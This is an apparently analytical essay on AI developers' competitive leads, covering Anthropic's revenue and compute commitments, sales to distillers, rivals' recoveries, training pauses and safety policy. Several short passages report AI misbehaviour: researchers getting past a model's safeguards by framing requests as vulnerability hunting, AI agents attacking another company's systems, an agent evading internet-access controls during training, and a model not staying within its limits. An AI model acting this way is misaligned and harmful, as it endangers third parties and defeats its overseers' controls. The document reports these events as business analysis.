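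Anthropic's revenue has to grow considerably to keep compute costs from taking a larger share of it. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute per dollar of revenue. It has commitments of $69.8 billion due in the following year, and to keep the same ratio it would need revenue of about $120 billion, 50% more than its October run rate. From then until the end of 2030, the commitments average $116 billion a year, which at the same ratio requires revenue of about $200 billion a year. These figures are rough because Anthropic will spread the cost of any equipment it buys over several years and may sign further contracts. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) similarly concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions, and warns that demand for products such as Claude Code could be close to saturation.

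Anthropic has time to adjust if growth is slower than expected. At the end of September it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the payments due in the next year. But that would not cover several bad years, because the larger payments come later.

Fixed payments also affect how a developer competes after it loses the lead. If its machines would otherwise stand idle, it gains by selling tokens at any price above the machines' running cost. Several developers with spare capacity could push prices down until none recovered the cost of the machines, and their customers would get most of the benefit. A developer can also use idle machines for research. Anthropic runs research and customers' requests on one shared pool of compute, so losing customers would free capacity to train its next model. Leaders and rivals with large fixed commitments are therefore unlikely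 to drop out soon after they fall behind.

### Revenue from distillers

Anthropic disclosed that 5–7% of its revenue in 2026 to date came from companies that used its products in violation of its policies. On nine months' revenue, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. OnlyCFO interprets the violations as mostly distillation by current or future competitors, which would mean they are paying Anthropic for help in catching up with it. Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation, but the November amendment added no detail on how much revenue doing so might cost, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

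Selling to distillers is worthwhile only if it shortens the lead by very little. Sales of $2 billion over nine months, at a serving margin of 85%, earn about $190 million a month after serving costs. If being ahead earns Anthropic an extra $500 million a month from other customers, and it has a 10% chance of losing the lead each month, the lead is worth $5 billion, ignoring discounting. Selling to distillers raises the monthly earnings to $690 million, but if distillation also raises the monthly chance of losing the lead to 14%, the total value falls to $4.9 billion and Anthropic would do better to refuse the sales.

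A single developer may have little choice but to sell to distillers, because a distiller that can't use Claude can often use a rival's model instead. If copies of the rival's model would be almost as good, blocking distillers would lose Anthropic their revenue, and its lead would still shrink nearly as fast. The leading developers would gain more by blocking distillers together, but each would be tempted to keep selling to some.

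Refusing to sell to distillers might also cost Anthropic less than the revenue from those sales. As long as other customers are waiting for compute, it can sell them the capacity that distillers were using. Anthropic would start to lose revenue once it had spare capacity, which is also when a developer that has fallen behind would most want the money.

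## Developers that stalled and developers that caught up

Google, DeepSeek, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI each lost or made up a lot of ground between 2023 and 2026. Their histories show how their user numbers and revenue changed afterward, which averages over dozens of models can't show.

### Google from Bard to Gemini 3

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Bard ran on a much weaker model. The month before, Bard had made a mistake about a space telescope in a promotional demonstration, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. In December 2023, Google announced a model that matched GPT-4 in Google's own tests, and it put the model on sale two months later. Google first led the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2025, two years after Bard opened.

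Google had the money to spend two years catching up. It designs its own AI chips and pays for them out of advertising income, so it never had to persuade investors that it could recover. In April 2023, the month of Sernau's memo, it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. In 2024 it rehired Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind almost all large language models, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

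Google's user numbers didn't follow its rank closely. Its Gemini app grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October, helped by a popular image editor, while OpenAI held first place. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on 18 November. Two weeks later Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI regained first place 23 days after losing it. In March 2026, after OpenAI had been ahead again for three months, ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites was still at least 19 percentage points lower than a year earlier. Google's gain in share outlasted its lead, probably because of its search engine and phones.

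### DeepSeek after R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. The chip maker Nvidia then lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day because investors feared that developers would need fewer chips.

The gap widened afterwards. DeepSeek's next big release, V4-Pro in April 2026, roughly matched a model that was eight and a half months old, and an updated version in August was about six months behind the record. Rivals could use what DeepSeek had published about R1, and American rivals could get more chips.

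R1's fame brought DeepSeek little lasting business among Western software teams. DeepSeek's share of the tokens on Vercel's gateway was still under 1% in April 2026 and rose sharply only from May, so a cheap new model did more to increase usage than R1's reputation. DeepSeek earned little from the increase because its tokens were so cheap. Other companies can also run its models on their own machines and keep the revenue.

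Most American businesses hardly use Chinese models. The share of AI-buying firms that pay for platforms offering them rose only from 4.5% in January 2026 to 5.8% in June. Ramp expected OpenAI and Anthropic to defend themselves with better distribution and products and with customers' trust. DeepSeek appeared twice that autumn on a list of trending software vendors in Ramp Economics Lab's *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, though a company can reach such a list by growing quickly from almost nothing.

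### Meta from Llama 4 to Muse

Meta was one point behind the leader on Epoch's index in July 2024 and 11.6 points behind when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Its reputation also suffered, because the version of Llama 4 that scored well on LM Arena was not the one it released. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new research group. The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 and cut the gap to 6.0 points.

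Halving the gap in a year means closing about 5% of it a month. The record was rising by about 14 points a year, so Meta had to gain almost 20 points to halve the gap. The gap then grew slightly, to 7.3 points in September.

The stall did little visible harm to Meta's revenue, which comes almost entirely from advertising. But Meta had to buy AI it couldn't build itself, and it became one of Anthropic's major customers. By autumn 2026 both Meta and Microsoft were making more use of their own AI tools, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*. A follower that catches up can therefore reduce the leader's sales even if it wins no outside customers.

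### Anthropic in the middle of 2026

At the start of June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, largely because of its early focus on business customers, but warned that its lead could be short-lived. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which took first place on Epoch's index by less than a point.

Three days later the American government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* explains that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to look for weaknesses in software. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses. The company trained a filter that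 blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The table shows how the share of American firms paying each company changed around these events, in percentage points. The figures come from Ramp, including Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis*, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Events |
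|---|---|---|---|
| June | +1.4 | −0.1 | Anthropic releases Fable 5, then suspends it |
| July | +1.1 | +0.2 | Fable 5 returns; OpenAI cuts prices |
| August | +0.3 | +0.1 | OpenAI's first training pause |
| September | +0.3 | +1.1 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, then pauses again; Anthropic releases Opus 5.5 |
| October | +1.1 | 0.0 | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra |

Ramp sometimes revises these shares. It first put OpenAI at 35.8% of firms in October 2025, but Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) gives 40.6% for that month, the same as a year later. So OpenAI's sudden jump on the index in May 2026 almost certainly came from a change in the data.

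The suspension did not stop Anthropic from gaining customers. It fell almost entirely in the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145%, so lost sales of Fable 5 can't explain the slowdown to 47% growth in the third. Customers who left in June and stayed away could explain some of the slowdown, but OpenAI was trying to win them before the suspension began. On 10 June, two days earlier, it offered businesses two free months of its coding tool, Codex, with software that moved their work over in one click. Anthropic responded within hours by raising Claude Code's weekly limits by 50%, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026).

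Fable 5 sold poorly after its suspension ended. In its first month, it made up 6% of the tokens that firms in a Ramp sample bought from Anthropic and 11% of their spending there. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending there. Ramp Economics Lab blamed Fable 5's price, which was twice Sol's. Mint reported that some users also disliked the model's guardrails. Anthropic also kept users' data for 30 days to monitor safety. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* shows that this rule was in place at launch, so the suspension didn't cause it. After 7 July, many subscribers had to pay extra to use the model. Nobody has measured how much each of these factors affected sales.

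Anthropic's growth rate fell mostly because it was growing from a much larger base. It added $6.9 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter, and if it had added the same amount in the third, its growth would still have dropped to 59%. It actually added $5.4 billion, so the shortfall to explain is about $1.5 billion.

Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, according to Anthropic's amended prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also told investors that it had sharply reduced sales to distillers. If distillers had supplied 7% of second-quarter revenue and all of them had left, that would account for another $800 million. Together, the two amounts would account for nearly all of the shortfall, even if no ordinary customers had left. But this shortfall is measured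 against steady growth in dollars, and investors had hoped for more. Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion by late October, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

OpenAI's results suggest that competition also mattered. Its revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter and by about 50%, to $10 billion, in the third, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*. Those growth rates imply the following additions to revenue.

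| Revenue added in the quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $6.9 billion | $5.4 billion |
| OpenAI | $1.0 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Anthropic's share of the total | 87% | 62% |

The two companies together added slightly more revenue in the third quarter than in the second, but OpenAI won more of the new business. Altman had signalled in July that he would cut the price of OpenAI's flagship by 75% to counter Claude's gains (Chang, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*, 2026). On OpenRouter, Anthropic's share of what customers spent on the two companies fell from three quarters to about half by September (Hindustan Times, *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*, 2026).

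Anthropic's growth appears to have stalled in late summer rather than June. Ramp's customers increased their spending on tokens by 42% in July, then by only 1.5% over August and September together. Their spending on Anthropic's tokens fell by 13% in September, the month in which GPT-6 Astra went on sale. Blodget (2026) also estimated in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that Anthropic's monthly revenue barely grew between July and September. Ramp's customers are only a rough guide to Anthropic's overall revenue, though. In October they spent 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens, while Anthropic's own run rate rose by about 14%.

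The effects of limited compute and complaints about quality are harder to separate. A compute shortage caused frequent Claude Code outages in the spring, which probably drove away some of the people who complained. The shortage lasted into the third quarter. But a developer short of capacity has little reason to lower its prices, so Anthropic's price cuts suggest it was also worried about rivals. thezvi put more weight on the models themselves, and expected Opus 5.5 to restore growth because it was clearly the best model available when it came out.

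In 2025, OpenAI earned nearly $3 for every dollar Anthropic earned, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar OpenAI earned.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in the same quarter. After its AI agents attacked another company's systems in July, it paused part of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its newest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September an agent got past the controls on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used software tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet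 curbs* (2026). A week later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given.

When the first pause began, OpenAI was close behind Anthropic on Epoch's index. Two weeks of progress is about half a point, far less than the uncertainty in a model's score, so the index can't detect a pause this short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it lifted the hold on the large run. By mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra was in the top two, so any drop in OpenAI's rank from shelving GPT-6.1 was brief.

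OpenAI's sales did not fall either. It gained more new business customers in September than in any other month since June. In October its share of firms did not change, while Anthropic's rose by 1.1 points. The missing model could have driven customers away, but Anthropic had just released Opus 5.5, which would have had the same effect, and Ramp's customers increased their spending on OpenAI's tokens by 2.1%, four times as fast as on Anthropic's.

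The damage could also come later, because a pause in training leaves the current product on sale and customers notice nothing until the next model is late. OpenAI has told investors to expect about $35 billion in revenue for 2026, according to Freedom Bunker. Given its first three quarters, that implies about $12.7 billion in the fourth, or growth of 27% instead of 50%. Lower prices could cause that slowdown as easily as the shelved model.

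Investors have been less forgiving than customers. At the start of December, OpenAI was still struggling to close a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic blamed Anthropic's listing. Large losses are another likely reason, and the reports don't single out the pauses as a cause.

### The missing comparison group

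These five companies attracted attention because something dramatic happened to them, and the group leaves out developers that fell behind and gave up. Inflection AI, for example, raised over $1 billion for its own chatbot, but Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024. Leaving out such companies makes catching up look more common than it is. Some of the recoveries may also just be bad luck ending.

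Four of the five companies also had access to tens of billions of dollars, so their recoveries are a poor guide to what a developer with less money could do. The episodes overlapped in 2026, when Anthropic's weak quarter was OpenAI's strong one, so neither can serve as a baseline for the other. A better test would compare many similar developers, only some of which paused, but the industry has too few.

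### What beliefs about persistence do to safety decisions

How long a developer expects a lead to last affects how cautious it thinks it can be. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, used to commit it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. A version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

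There is a reasonable argument for the condition. A pause by the clear leader stops the most advanced AI in the world from improving for a while, whereas if one of several level developers pauses, the others carry on and the world may be no safer. But developers that are nearly level are also the most tempted to take risks, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, and the condition doesn't require them to pause.

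Anthropic has rarely had a lead that most people would call significant. In September 2026 it was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI, a lead of about three weeks. A developer also can't tell how long its lead will last, as OpenAI's experience with o1 and o3 showed. Rivals may have better models they haven't released, which gives a cautious manager one more reason to conclude that the lead is too small for a pause.

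Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Yeni Şafak. Fable 5's guardrails and data rule suggest that safeguards can also put off customers without making a model less capable.

Forecasts made during the Fable 5 suspension support the view that a short interruption does a developer little harm. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) barely changed its central forecast for Anthropic, a listing near $1.1 trillion in late 2026, though it gave more weight to very bad outcomes. Anthropic listed about four weeks before the forecast's median date, and at a higher price. Customers can also return easily. Businesses told Ramp Economics Lab that their contracts with AI developers are not very restrictive and that the customer usually has the stronger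 bargaining position.

The opposite view is that some customers never return, and the clearest case is political. The American government blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, and by mid-June the Department of War said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Claude, according to Fortune (2026). Defense chief Pete Hegseth called the break permanent. Even under orders to leave, the department took about three months to move two thirds of its work, and a customer that has gone to that much trouble is unlikely to go back soon.

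When customers rarely switch, a developer that pauses loses less revenue at first but can lose more in total, because the customers who leave are slow to return. Suppose a developer sells $1 billion a month and falls behind during a pause. If 20% of its business leaves and returns two months later, it loses $400 million in sales. If only 2% leaves but stays away for four years, it loses $960 million. Early losses are small in the second case, so the first months after a pause are a poor guide to its full cost. The loss could be larger in a growing market, because new customers who choose a rival during the pause may also stay there.

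Managers who think a lead compounds have the strongest reason not to pause. thezvi reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. A company that believes this would fear that even a few weeks' delay could put it behind permanently. If leads fade within months regardless, a company gives up much less by pausing, though the pause also gives the world less time before another developer reaches the same capability.

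If the whole industry slowed down, developers could be cautious with much less risk of falling behind. Dario Amodei called for such a slowdown in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing outside evaluators with employee-level access, common safety standards and international coordination on the rate of progress. Altman also promised to accept such evaluators, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Anthropic has committed only to the evaluators, and thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone. The company released new models on 28 September and 7 October.

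Critics called the informal agreement a cartel. Slowing everyone equally does have the side effect of making existing leads last longer. If every developer worked at half speed, a lead would last twice as long and, if the extra profit each month stayed the same, earn the leader about twice as much. Followers would have good reason to refuse to slow down unless the leader let them catch up first, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.
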